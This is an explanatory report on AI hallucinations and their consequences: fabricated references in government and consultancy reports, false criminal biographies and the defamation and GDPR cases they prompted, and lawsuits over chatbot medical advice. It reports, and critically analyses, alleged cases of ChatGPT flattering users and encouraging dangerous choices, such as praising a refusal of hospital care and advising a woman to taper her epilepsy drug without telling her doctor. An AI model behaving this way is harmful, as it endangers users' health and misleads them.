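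Committee members worried that the two officials might become scapegoats for a failure that involved many others. Malatsi conceded that the department had "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge". He and Jordan-Dyani insisted that using AI was not misconduct in itself. They objected because the officials had not disclosed it and nobody had verified the sources.

South Africa's Department of Home Affairs had the same problem on a larger scale. According to iAfrica, News24 found more than 100 fabricated references in a revised white paper on citizenship, immigration and refugees, which the Cabinet had also approved. TechCentral (2026) reported that two officials were suspended there too.

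### Consultants and a health commission

Similar errors appeared in 2025 in reports by the consulting firm Deloitte and by a US presidential commission on children's health.

| Document | What was false | Who found it | Was AI use admitted? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's review of the system that penalizes Australian jobseekers | Academic works that don't exist and an invented quotation from a court ruling | Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic | Yes, in the corrected version | Corrected report and partial refund |
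| Deloitte's health workforce plan for Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada | At least four citations | The Independent, a local news outlet | Yes, for a small number of citations | Deloitte stood by its recommendations |
| The US "Make Our Children Healthy Again" report | At least seven studies | NOTUS, a Washington news site | No | The government replaced references and kept the report |

Deloitte refunded the last instalment of its Australian contract, about A$98,000 of a total of about A$440,000. Some accounts wrongly give the full contract price as the refund. The Canadian figure of almost C$1.6 million is also a price, the amount the province paid for the plan.

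In the corrected Australian report, Deloitte disclosed that it had used OpenAI's GPT-4o, but did not blame it for the errors. In the American case, the evidence that AI was used is indirect but strong, because some web addresses in the footnotes contained a tag that OpenAI's tools attach to citations. The White House described the problems as formatting issues, which could explain a broken link but not a citation to a study that its supposed author never wrote.

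### Invented books and invented history

Fabrications also reach people who have no reason to look at a reference list. In May 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list of 15 books, 10 of which did not exist. The list credited the invented books to real novelists and described their plots. One was a climate novel, *Tidewater Dreams*, supposedly by Isabel Allende. The freelance writer who compiled the list admitted using AI and not checking the result.

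The newspaper's journalists had not edited the list. It came in a supplement from King Features, which sells ready-made content to newspapers, and the *Philadelphia Inquirer* carried it as well. As in South Africa, each organization relied on the one before it. A chatbot answer that one person had failed to check therefore appeared under the names of two large newspapers, though the harm to any reader was small, perhaps a wasted trip to a bookshop.

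In June 2024, UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, warned that chatbots were describing events in the Holocaust that never happened. In its examples, ChatGPT described campaigns of "Holocaust by drowning", in which the Nazis supposedly drowned Jews in rivers and lakes, and Google's Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, produced false quotations from witnesses.

These examples show that the two chatbots could invent such things, but not how often they did, and their developers have since replaced both models. Even rare inventions are a concern, because people who deny the Holocaust already claim that witnesses made up their testimony, and an invented atrocity with an invented witness gives them a real falsehood to cite. A student who learns that one account is false may also start to doubt true ones. An ordinary reader would find it much harder to disprove an invented massacre than an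 invented football match, because there is no equivalent of a fixture list for everything that happened in a war.

### When the conclusions may still be sound

A report's conclusions can be right even if some of its references are false. Rudge, who exposed the errors in Deloitte's Australian review, was reluctant to dismiss the whole document because other evidence supported its criticisms of the penalty system. The invented sources made it easier to ignore those criticisms, which mattered to jobseekers who had lost payments under the system.

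The West Midlands report had a similar effect. Some people in Birmingham posed a real threat to Maccabi's supporters, but the force had played this down and emphasized the supporters' own behaviour, partly on the basis of false claims. Once those claims were exposed as false, people who had opposed the ban had good reason to distrust the rest of the force's intelligence, including the part that was correct.

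South Africa's department at first told News24 that "technical referencing matters" did not affect the draft's substance or integrity. It was still trying to establish where the references had come from, so it could not have known this. The claim may still have been right, because the draft's main proposals, such as an AI ethics board and a fund to compensate people harmed by AI, could be good or bad ideas whether or not a cited article in the *South African Journal of Philosophy* exists. But when Malatsi withdrew the draft, he said that the failure had "compromised the integrity and credibility" of the policy.

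A department that wants to save a document could list every statement that cites an invented work and show what other evidence supports it. This would have been easy for the Home Affairs white paper, where the false references appeared only in the reference list and the text never cited them, so no argument depended on them. But a list of works that its writers never used, and could not have used, still misrepresents the research behind the policy.

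Withdrawing the draft delayed South Africa's AI policy by about a year. The Cabinet approved the withdrawal in June, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026), and ITWeb reported that a notice dated 12 June made it official. In May, the department planned to publish a new draft for comment in January 2027. By September, it had moved the date to March, according to Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, and Whitehead (2026), in *We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography*. Companies and public bodies that had started to prepare comments on the first draft will have to review the new one.

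### Rules on disclosure and checking

Moonstone reports that South Africa's communications department has responded by starting to write an internal framework that will require staff to disclose their use of AI, validate the output and take responsibility for it. The department is also working on guidance for other departments with the National School of Government, which trains public servants. A panel of seven unpaid outside experts will review the new draft's evidence and references, while the department's own staff write it. Home Affairs has promised to review every policy document from the past three and a half years, a period that begins around the release of ChatGPT, according to iAfrica.

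Disclosure rules depend on people following them, and in both of the main cases the people who used AI did not tell their superiors. Malatsi told the committee that some officials will fail to disclose their use of AI, deliberately or not, so a department also needs checks that work without their cooperation. Forbidding AI is no more reliable, since the use of Copilot in the West Midlands was already unauthorized.

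The Home Affairs Committee also criticized the safety advisory group for accepting the ban on so little evidence that it had to ask for more afterwards. It recommended that the government's review of guidance for such groups consider how much they should challenge what the police tell them. If the group had asked for the source of each claim, it might have caught both the assumption about 5,000 Dutch officers and the match from Copilot.

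The simplest check for a policy document is to have someone other than the author open every source before publication. South Africa's draft cited 39 works besides the submissions, and most of the genuine articles came with a link or a DOI. Looking up the rest would have taken a few hours, and the check would have worked whether or not anyone mentioned ChatGPT.

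## False biographies and the people they describe

A false crime attributed to a real person is harder to remove than an invented article in a policy document. An editor can delete the article once someone has looked it up, but a chatbot can repeat the accusation whenever someone asks about the person. The answers appear in private conversations, so the person may never find out. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen from Trondheim, Norway, found out in 2024 because he asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely described him as a convicted murderer, alongside correct details such as his home town and the number and sex of his children.

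### How a crime gets attached to the wrong person

Hardly anyone had written about Holmen online. Asked a question like "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?", a model with no facts about the person often invents a biography instead of declining to answer. The invented biography may have included a crime because private people mostly get into the news when something terrible happens. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, since nobody has traced the answer to its source. The correct details made the falsehood worse because a neighbour would have recognized Holmen from them.

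Chatbots can also confuse people who share a name. Jeffery Battle is an aerospace educator, and Jeffrey Battle is a convicted terrorist. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing combined true information about both men in one answer, which introduced the educator and then falsely gave him the other man's conviction. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* points out that the word "however" joined the two biographies. Search doesn't prevent this error and can cause it, because it may retrieve accurate pages about two people that the model then has to tell apart. The educator sued Microsoft, but in October 2024 the court sent the dispute to private arbitration.

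A chatbot can also confuse the person who reports a crime with the person who committed it. Martin Bernklau, a German journalist, spent years covering trials in and around Tübingen. When he entered his name and town into Microsoft's Copilot in 2024, it falsely described him as having committed crimes like those he had covered. German newspapers print the reporter's full name with a trial story but usually shorten or omit the defendant's. A model that learns which words occur together could easily connect the crime with the only full name on the page.

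Chatbots can also accuse witnesses of the crimes they reported. ChatGPT falsely described Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, as one of the guilty parties in a bribery scandal he had helped to expose. He threatened to sue in 2023 but did not take the case to court.

### A cancelled concert

The Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax, cancelled a concert by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac because one of Google's AI Overviews falsely described him as a convicted sex offender. According to a May 2026 report on the website of the radio station CKOM, the First Nation confronted him with the summary before cancelling. MacIsaac has said the claims came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same surname. A few days after he learned of the summary, he went on stage afraid for his safety.

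The evidence of harm in MacIsaac's case is stronger than in most case reports because it doesn't depend only on his account; the First Nation publicly apologized to him. His is also one of the few cases in which a reader clearly believed a false biography and acted on it.

MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario in February 2026 for $1.5 million. He argued that Google would owe substantial punitive damages if a human spokesperson had made these claims, and should not owe less because its software made them. Google had said in December that it uses such mistakes to improve the system. MacIsaac ended the suit on 29 July (Powless, 2026, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*), so no court will rule on his argument.

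### What a defamation claim must show

Defamation law differs between countries and between US states, but an American claimant generally has to prove that the publisher made a false statement of fact about them, that at least one other person received it, that the publisher was at fault, and that the statement caused harm.

The required degree of fault depends on who the claimant is. Private individuals usually have to show negligence, meaning that the publisher did not take reasonable care. Public figures have to show "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. When the publisher is a company, the claimant has to prove that the people responsible for the publication had this state of mind.

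Three American suits test these requirements on different facts.

| | Walters v. OpenAI | Wolf River v. Google | Starbuck v. Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would a reader take it as fact? | No, according to the court | Undecided | Undecided |
| Who received it? | One journalist | Customers, allegedly | Disputed |
| Fault required | Walters proved neither negligence nor malice | Probably negligence | Actual malice |
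| Harm | None, as Walters conceded | Cancelled contracts, allegedly | Emotional distress, allegedly |
| Latest ruling | For OpenAI, May 2025 | Returned to a state court, January 2026 | Allowed to proceed, July 2026 |

### Walters: a reader who didn't believe it

In 2023, the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. The answer falsely described Mark Walters, a radio host, as a defendant accused of embezzling the foundation's money. The lawsuit was real, but Walters was not a party to it and nobody had accused him of embezzlement.

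Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on three grounds, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had warned him that it couldn't open the document he had linked to, and that the lawsuit was more recent than its training data. OpenAI's terms of use also warned of errors, and Riehl knew from experience that the program produced what he called "flat-out fictional responses". He had a copy of the real complaint, and within about 90 minutes he had established that the accusation was false. According to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, OpenAI also argued that he had never repeated the story to anyone as true.

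The second ground was that Walters had not shown fault. He argued that it was negligent to release a program that OpenAI knew would fabricate information. Cason replied that this reasoning would make even a careful developer liable for every mistake. Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently, and did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who described its precautions as industry-leading. The third ground was that Walters had suffered no damage, which he conceded.

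Tedone (2026) notes in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that the three grounds were independent, so Walters would have lost on any one of them. The law professor Eric Goldman points out in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025) that the case was too weak to settle much about stronger ones. He adds that if a warning is enough to defeat a claim, such lawsuits are pointless. He also worries about judging developers by industry standards, because OpenAI is large enough to set them.

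OpenAI argued that the outcome would have been the same for a newspaper, book or blog. The argument is convincing on damages, since someone who admits to having suffered no harm could recover little from a newspaper either. It is less convincing on warnings. Newspapers don't routinely warn readers that their reports may be false, and in Li and Aral's experiment, explaining the weaknesses of AI search made no difference to average trust. Riehl disbelieved what he read because of his own experience and the document in front of him, and most people who look up a stranger have neither.

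### Wolf River: customers who cancelled

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers told the company they had backed out after a Google search, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. Google's AI Overviews had falsely described Wolf River as being sued by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. Mealey's' *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview* (2025) describes a real legal action by the attorney general against several other solar companies, to which the AI summary had allegedly added Wolf River.

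Wolf River also alleges that Google's summary cited numerous sources, none of which contained the claim. If so, a customer could have discovered the error by opening the links, though few readers open them.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes the most specific allegation, that a customer asked Wolf River about the supposed lawsuit on 5 March 2025 and cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that the lawsuit didn't exist. If this is accurate, the company's correction did not undo the effect of the summary.

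The size of the loss is less certain. Wolf River first put its 2024 damages at $24.7 million, and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. Even the first figure equals the full price of about 165 contracts at $150,000 each, and the profit lost on a contract is less than its price. The individual cancellations Wolf River describes add up to hundreds of thousands of dollars. They are enough to make its case much stronger than Walters', particularly because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure, in which case it would not need to prove actual malice.

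The courts have so far ruled only on where the case should be heard, not on whether Google defamed anyone. Google moved the case to federal court in June 2025, 87 days after receiving a letter that stated the damages. The limit for doing so was 30 days, so in January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to the Minnesota state court.

### Starbuck: invented sources and two letters

Robby Starbuck campaigns against corporate diversity programmes. In October 2025, he sued Google in Delaware for $15 million over 22 statements by its AI tools, which falsely accused him of sexual offences, violence and other crimes. Google does not claim that any of the statements is true. Starbuck alleges that the tools also invented news articles and court documents to support the accusations.

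The 22 statements in Starbuck's lawsuit date from 14 August to 17 October 2025, long after Gemini had replaced Bard. Starbuck cites Bard's errors mainly to show that Google already knew about the problem. But Google replied publicly that most of his complaints concerned Bard's errors, which it had dealt with in 2023, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. News coverage has also presented the lawsuit as a case about Bard.

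Google argued that Starbuck had not identified who received the statements and had not shown actual malice or damage. On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams rejected all three arguments and let the case proceed (*Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). She did not decide whether Google was liable, because at this stage a Delaware judge accepts the claimant's factual allegations as true and asks only whether the claim could possibly succeed.

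On the first argument, Starbuck described two people who approached him in 2025. One had read a false claim in a Google answer that Starbuck took part in the US Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. The other belonged to a mothers' group that was deciding whether to support his business causes, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI*. A member had found a Google AI biography of him that mentioned false assault allegations. Starbuck had not named either person, and his lawyer acknowledged that finding them could be difficult.

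Starbuck also alleges that the false statements reached 2,843,917 users, a number that came from Google's AI. Google objected that he was relying on figures from a program he called a habitual fabricator. Adams replied that she had to allow for the possibility that the number was right. It is very weak evidence, though, because a language model doesn't normally have access to records of other people's conversations, so the number is probably another fabrication. The lawyers in Mata v. Avianca made a similar mistake when they asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had given them were real.

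Part of Starbuck's case on actual malice has the same problem. He alleges that Gemini admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whom Google's executives dislike. Adams called the theory "sensational" but would not dismiss it before the parties had exchanged evidence. The law professor Eugene Volokh argues on his blog that such admissions are red herrings, because a chatbot's statements about its maker are not evidence of what its maker did.

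Starbuck's stronger argument is that Google had notice. He complained publicly on X in December 2023, tagging Google and its chief executive, and again in February 2024. A Google employee contacted him after the first complaint and later wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google's legal department then received letters from him dated 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements came after those letters. Adams hadn't seen the letters and didn't know which falsehoods they mentioned, so their value to the argument depends on their contents.

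Google also relied on Walters and on the warnings it shows users. Adams noted that the Georgia judge in Walters had ruled after seeing the evidence, including which warnings Riehl had received. Adams had no evidence of what warnings Google's users saw. Delaware law doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement. Adams found that the distress Starbuck described was enough damage for the case to continue.

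She mentioned that inventing sources can support a finding of actual malice. This makes sense for human writers, who know when they have made up a source, but an invented source is much weaker evidence against a company whose chatbot invents them on all kinds of subjects. The invented articles matter more for whether readers believe an accusation, because one that appears to come from a newspaper looks as though a journalist has already checked it.

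The next stage is discovery, when each side has to hand over relevant evidence. In September 2026, Calvert's *Defamation by AI Hallucination* still discussed the malice theory as an open question.

### Warnings, provocation and ignored letters

Developers argue that they disclose the risk of error and can't know in advance what a model will write. They also point out that a determined user can provoke a false answer. Google says manipulative prompts produced the "admissions" in Starbuck's case. A false statement that only the claimant has seen has not damaged their reputation. Google's records could settle much of the dispute if they show who asked about Starbuck, how they worded their questions, and what answers they received.

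Claimants reply that companies promote these tools as sources of information and can't rely on small print when people believe them. They also argue that a company can't claim ignorance once it has received a complaint. Quinn Emanuel notes that the law usually judges fault at the time of publication. That helps a newspaper that receives a complaint after printing a story. But a chatbot writes a new answer for every user, and each answer is arguably a new publication, so the company can already have received a complaint when the chatbot repeats a false claim.

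The next falsehood may be different from the last, which makes it harder for claimants to show fault. Google can't tell from a letter about a false assault allegation that its program will later invent a shooting. But four of the 22 statements repeated the false claim about the Capitol riot. If Starbuck's letters mentioned that claim, Google had a chance to stop the repeats, and its failure would be good evidence of fault. It is also fair to ask why a company that keeps receiving complaints about one person doesn't stop its chatbot from answering questions about him.

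Starbuck had already sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot falsely linked him to the same riot. The two sides settled that August, and Meta reportedly agreed to hire him as a consultant on political bias in its AI. The settlement suggests that ignoring complaints can be expensive, but it sets no legal precedent.

American companies may also try to rely on Section 230, a law that protects websites from liability for content supplied by others. Quinn Emanuel considers it unsettled whether the law covers chatbots, while the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with Volokh, argues that it does not protect text generated by AI. The Hoover view seems stronger when the model invented the accusation, since nobody else supplied it. The law's application is less clear when a chatbot's summary repeats a false web page. Users who repeat a false biography can also be sued,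 and their chat history may show whether they had reason to doubt it.

### Court rulings in Germany

German courts have moved faster. In September 2025, a Hamburg court issued an interim order against Elon Musk's company xAI, whose chatbot Grok had made a false statement about the funding of the campaign group Campact. On 28 May 2026, a Munich court issued a preliminary injunction against Google over its AI Overviews summaries about two publishers. According to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, this was the first German ruling to hold Google directly responsible for defamatory content in these summaries.

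In the Munich case, Google's autocomplete suggested the word "scam" after the publishers' names, and the summary for that search falsely linked them to scams, according to UTS (2026), an Australian university. Unlike the leading question about Boris Johnson, this wording came from Google itself.

The court treated the summary as Google's own words (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*). This matters because German courts have generally held search engines liable for ordinary results only after someone notifies them of an obvious violation. Ordinary results link to what other people have written, whereas an AI Overview is new text, and its claims may appear on none of the linked pages. The court also found that free speech protections don't cover such statements because an algorithm produces them, according to the magazine Security Management. Google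 said the overwhelming majority of its summaries are accurate and announced an appeal.

These cases are easier to win than the American ones, partly because the claimants asked for less. A German claimant who only wants a court to prohibit a false statement doesn't have to prove fault or financial loss. The order stops the company from repeating that statement, but it doesn't compensate the claimant for a lost contract or cover a differently worded falsehood that the court never considered.

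Prosecutors in Tübingen declined to pursue Bernklau's criminal complaint because no human being had written the accusations. That reasoning may be right for criminal defamation, which requires a person who intends to make the statement, but it leaves the victim with nobody to accuse. Victims can avoid this problem by bringing a civil claim against whoever operates the system.

### Accuracy under data protection law

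European data protection law offers another remedy, even if no one else has seen the falsehood. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors without delay. People can ask an organization what data it holds about them and have mistakes corrected. If it refuses, they can complain to a national regulator for free, and the regulator can order changes or impose a fine.

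The Austrian privacy group noyb has used this law twice against OpenAI. Its first complaint, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could block it only by blocking all information about that person. A wrong birthday is trivial, but it makes a good test of the law because nobody can dispute the correct date.

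The second complaint, in March 2025, was about Holmen. By then, ChatGPT could search the web for information about people, and it had stopped describing him as a murderer. noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model, where Holmen couldn't check it, and that a notice about possible errors does not excuse a company from the duty of accuracy. It asked the Norwegian regulator to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the false output and adjust the model.

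OpenAI can argue that a language model predicts likely words, with no guarantee that they are true. In May 2024, European regulators' joint taskforce on ChatGPT acknowledged that such a system can produce invented output. But it concluded that warning users about this, though helpful, does not satisfy the duty of accuracy, because people are likely to take the answers as true.

### Correcting a model or blocking its answers

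The law is written for records that can be corrected. A clerk can find a wrong birthday in a customer database and replace it. A language model has no such entry for Holmen, and it may have generated the false claim that he was convicted from general patterns.

Regulators disagree about whether they can require changes to a model that gives false answers about people. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model does not store personal data, so people can demand corrections to a chatbot's answers but not to the model itself. On that view, blocking a false answer is enough. The European Data Protection Board said that December that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must examine each case. Its position would in principle allow a regulator to require changes to the model.

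Further training may make a model less likely to produce a particular falsehood. Researchers can also edit individual facts inside a model, but the change doesn't always carry over to questions worded differently. With either method, nobody can test every question that might bring the falsehood back. In April 2023, Italy's regulator told OpenAI to let people correct false information about themselves or, where that was technically impossible, have it erased.

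The crudest solution is to block a person's name. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error when it was about to write certain names, including Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley, the law professor it had falsely linked to sexual harassment. Such a filter reliably blocks the accusation, but it also blocks accurate answers about that person and everyone who shares the name. A politician or a business owner might not want to disappear from a tool that so many people use to look things up.

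Search is a better remedy for people with a substantial public record, because the model can use pages about them. For someone like Bernklau, whose public record consists largely of coverage of other people's crimes, search may lead the model to repeat the same mistake. For private people, the safest answer is usually that the chatbot has found nothing reliable about them. A developer could train a model to give that answer whenever it has no source for a criminal allegation, without waiting for a complaint from each person it might accuse.

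## People hurt or left out of pocket after following a chatbot

A bad answer about medicine, fares or hiking trails can hurt the person who asked, whereas a false biography does harm when other people believe it. The best-documented medical case is that of a 60-year-old man who poisoned himself with sodium bromide, a chemical that looks much like table salt.

### The man who replaced his salt

In *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, doctors describe treating a man who came to an emergency department worried that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no history of mental or physical illness. He was very thirsty but suspicious of the water staff offered him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily for psychiatric care.

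The first clue was a blood test that showed far too much chloride but normal sodium. The laboratory's method is known to register large amounts of bromide as chloride. A more specific test eventually found 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. His psychosis faded over three weeks of treatment, and he was still well two weeks after going home.

As he improved, he explained that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and noticed that all the advice concerned the sodium. He decided to cut out the chloride as an experiment. He had read in a conversation with ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, so for three months he used sodium bromide he had bought online.

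The doctors therefore know what poisoned him and have his account of why he took it, but they never saw the conversation, so they don't know what ChatGPT wrote. They could only infer from the dates that the model was GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When they asked GPT-3.5 what can replace chloride, the answer included bromide. It also included a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

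Judging a case like this depends on whether the text was fabricated, whether the person acted because of it, what would probably have happened otherwise, and whether anyone still has the conversation. If the patient saw something like the answer the doctors got, it was not fabricated, since bromide does replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, but it lacked a necessary warning. The plan to give up chloride was his own, but ChatGPT seems to have suggested the substitute. Without ChatGPT, he might have dropped the idea or found bromide elsewhere, though an ordinary search for sodium bromide would probably have shown that it is toxic.

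The evidence supports little more than the word "influenced" in the report's title. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) accuses the New York Post of sensationalizing the case with a headline about "dangerous ChatGPT advice". OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms, which tell users not to use its services for diagnosis or treatment, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*.

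### The Winters lawsuit

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 22 July 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) sets out his allegations. No court has ruled on them.

On 4 June 2025, Winters had a sudden dizzy spell at home, and four days later a worse one forced him to stop mid-sermon. An emergency crew examined him and told him he seemed stable. He took leave and spent most of the next five weeks in a recliner, consulting ChatGPT about his symptoms. The complaint alleges that it diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and encouraged him to keep still. It also allegedly indicated that his condition would become serious only after another eight to ten episodes. When he mentioned that people at his church thought he was crazy not to go to hospital, it called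 his choice "incredibly brave".

On 13 July, ChatGPT described tenderness in his groin as "not something dangerous". Hours later he nearly died of a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block arteries in the lungs.

Some of this looks fabricated. A hospital doctor wrote, "I do not believe he has any dysautonomia", and the threshold of eight to ten episodes has no obvious medical basis. In much of the rest, ChatGPT agreed with a man who had lost patience with doctors and wanted to recover at home. In October 2024, it had advised him to see a healthcare provider about a numb thigh, but the complaint alleges that such advice became rarer the more he used the program.

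The medical evidence on cause is mixed. His doctors concluded that the clots had formed because he moved so little, which supports his claim. But they also thought that smaller clots might have caused the earlier dizziness. In that case, the advice to rest can't have caused the first clots. A scan in June might have found them, though, and the delay in getting one would have done more harm than sitting in the recliner. However, the emergency crew had seen him on 8 June without recognizing an emergency. He also felt faint whenever he moved, so he might have stayed in the chair even without the advice.

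He had other sources of advice besides ChatGPT. His wife is a registered nurse, and the complaint states that family members urged him to get care. Winters argues that the chatbot turned him against them, but a jury could conclude that he would have refused care anyway.

The complaint reproduces many of the messages, so their wording is unlikely to be disputed much. But his lawyers chose which ones to include, and OpenAI may present others. Even by the complaint's account, ChatGPT suggested discussing some possible diseases with a neurologist.

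According to Quartz (2026), OpenAI replied that "ChatGPT is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care, and that newer versions are better at recognizing when someone needs a professional. It also objected that attributing medical decisions entirely to chatbots oversimplifies them. That is a fair point about Winters, who had plenty of contrary advice. But OpenAI invites people to upload their health records to a service called ChatGPT Health, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*. Winters has asked the court to suspend that service until independent evaluators have reviewed it.

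### The death of Bowen Wan

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old Amazon engineer in Seattle, had had epilepsy since her teens. Her parents sued OpenAI and Altman on 27 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) summarizes their complaint, which no court has yet tested.

Amazon was eliminating Wan's job, and she feared that her epilepsy drug, lamotrigine, was affecting her speech just as she needed to do well in interviews. The complaint alleges that on 16 January 2026, ChatGPT started her on a plan to cut her dose from 400 milligrams a day to nothing in about 25 days. ChatGPT allegedly advised her not to mention this at a doctor's appointment on 29 January, and praised her for declining a blood test that would have measured the drug. She died on about 12 February. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

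Wan wrote to ChatGPT in Chinese and averaged more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025, according to *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026), a New York Times investigation reprinted by The Straits Times. *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI* (Colliander, 2026) reports that the New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages and counted at least 158 times she expressed worry. Within days of starting the plan, she described confusion, gaps in time and episodes like her old seizures, and ChatGPT told her that her brain was adjusting. In her last message, on 11 February, she asked about a pain in her head, and ChatGPT answered that it was not dangerous.

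At least one of ChatGPT's answers seems to have been an outright fabrication. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, reports that Wan asked whether she could cut up her antidepressant pills without telling her doctor. ChatGPT approved, and called this a common form of "self-initiated dosage adjustment" that some doctors tacitly permit. Several medical professionals told the New York Times that they had never heard of the term.

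The lamotrigine plan was bad advice more than invented fact. The drug's US label recommends reducing the dose in stages over at least two weeks, so 25 days was not unusually fast. But those instructions are for patients with a medical reason to stop. Wan's epilepsy specialist, Nicholas Poolos, told the New York Times that withdrawing a drug that was clearly working would have been malpractice for him. If the allegations are right, the plan also kept her doctor from learning about symptoms that should have ended it.

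Wan had wanted lower doses of her medicines before, and might have cut down on her own. But she kept asking whether she was in danger, so she might well have stopped if the answer had been yes.

People with epilepsy can die this way while taking their medicine, so her death alone doesn't show that the plan killed her. US neurologists' guidelines put the risk at about 1 in 1,000 a year for adults with epilepsy. Even if Wan's risk was ten times higher because she still had seizures, her chance of dying this way in any given month would have been about 1 in 1,200. She died around the time the plan was due to bring her dose to zero, and the lamotrigine in her blood was about a fifth of the lowest normal treatment level, so a coincidence is possible but unlikely.

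OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said Wan had used an older version of ChatGPT. The company withdrew that model, GPT-4o, on 13 February, the day after she is thought to have died. Colliander adds that OpenAI considers its newer models better at recognizing emergencies.

### Related lawsuits

In October 2026, David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington, also sued OpenAI. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026), he alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, gave him doses and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. He was hospitalized with mental health problems soon after he started consulting it. The allegations describe bad advice and agreement with his choice, not invented sources. The timing doesn't by itself show that ChatGPT caused his problems, because a person whose mental health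 is getting worse has more reason to start asking a chatbot about it. OpenAI's statement in the Winters case, that ChatGPT should never replace diagnosis or treatment, would apply to his claim too.

The family of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, sued in May 2026 over his fatal overdose a year earlier. ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son’s drug-induced death* reports the allegation that ChatGPT advised him to take Xanax, a sedative, for nausea caused by kratom, a herbal supplement. Nelson had already taken the kratom and had been asking about combinations of drugs and alcohol for months, so ChatGPT probably didn't start his drug use. The family's case is stronger on the Xanax, if the messages show that he took it because of ChatGPT's answer. According to Moneywise, he had also drunk alcohol, so it is harder to say how much the advice contributed to his death.

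### Lost money and wasted journeys

It is easier to show that a chatbot caused harm when the harm is a loss of money. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that he could buy a ticket, travel, and claim the discount within 90 days. He flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price, but the airline refused to refund the difference because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

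Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, so nobody could dispute its wording. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found that he had reasonably relied on the answer and would not have flown at short notice if he had known he would pay full fare. Air Canada pointed out that the answer linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal replied that a customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is right and another wrong. It awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

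The chatbot gave its refund answer a few weeks before ChatGPT's release, and Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked. People often cite the case as an example of AI "hallucination", but the chatbot may have been a simpler program with an outdated or badly written answer. The ruling didn't depend on which it was, and Moffatt lost money by believing a false rule in either case.

Travellers have also set out for places that don't exist. In September 2025, the BBC reported that a Peruvian guide, Miguel Angel Gongora Meza, had come across two tourists preparing to hike alone to the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay". They showed him a vivid description from an AI program. The name combines two real places that have nothing to do with the description. The tourists had paid nearly $160 to get to a rural road near the supposed canyon. Gongora Meza warned that travellers misled in this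 way could end up at 4,000 metres with no phone signal.

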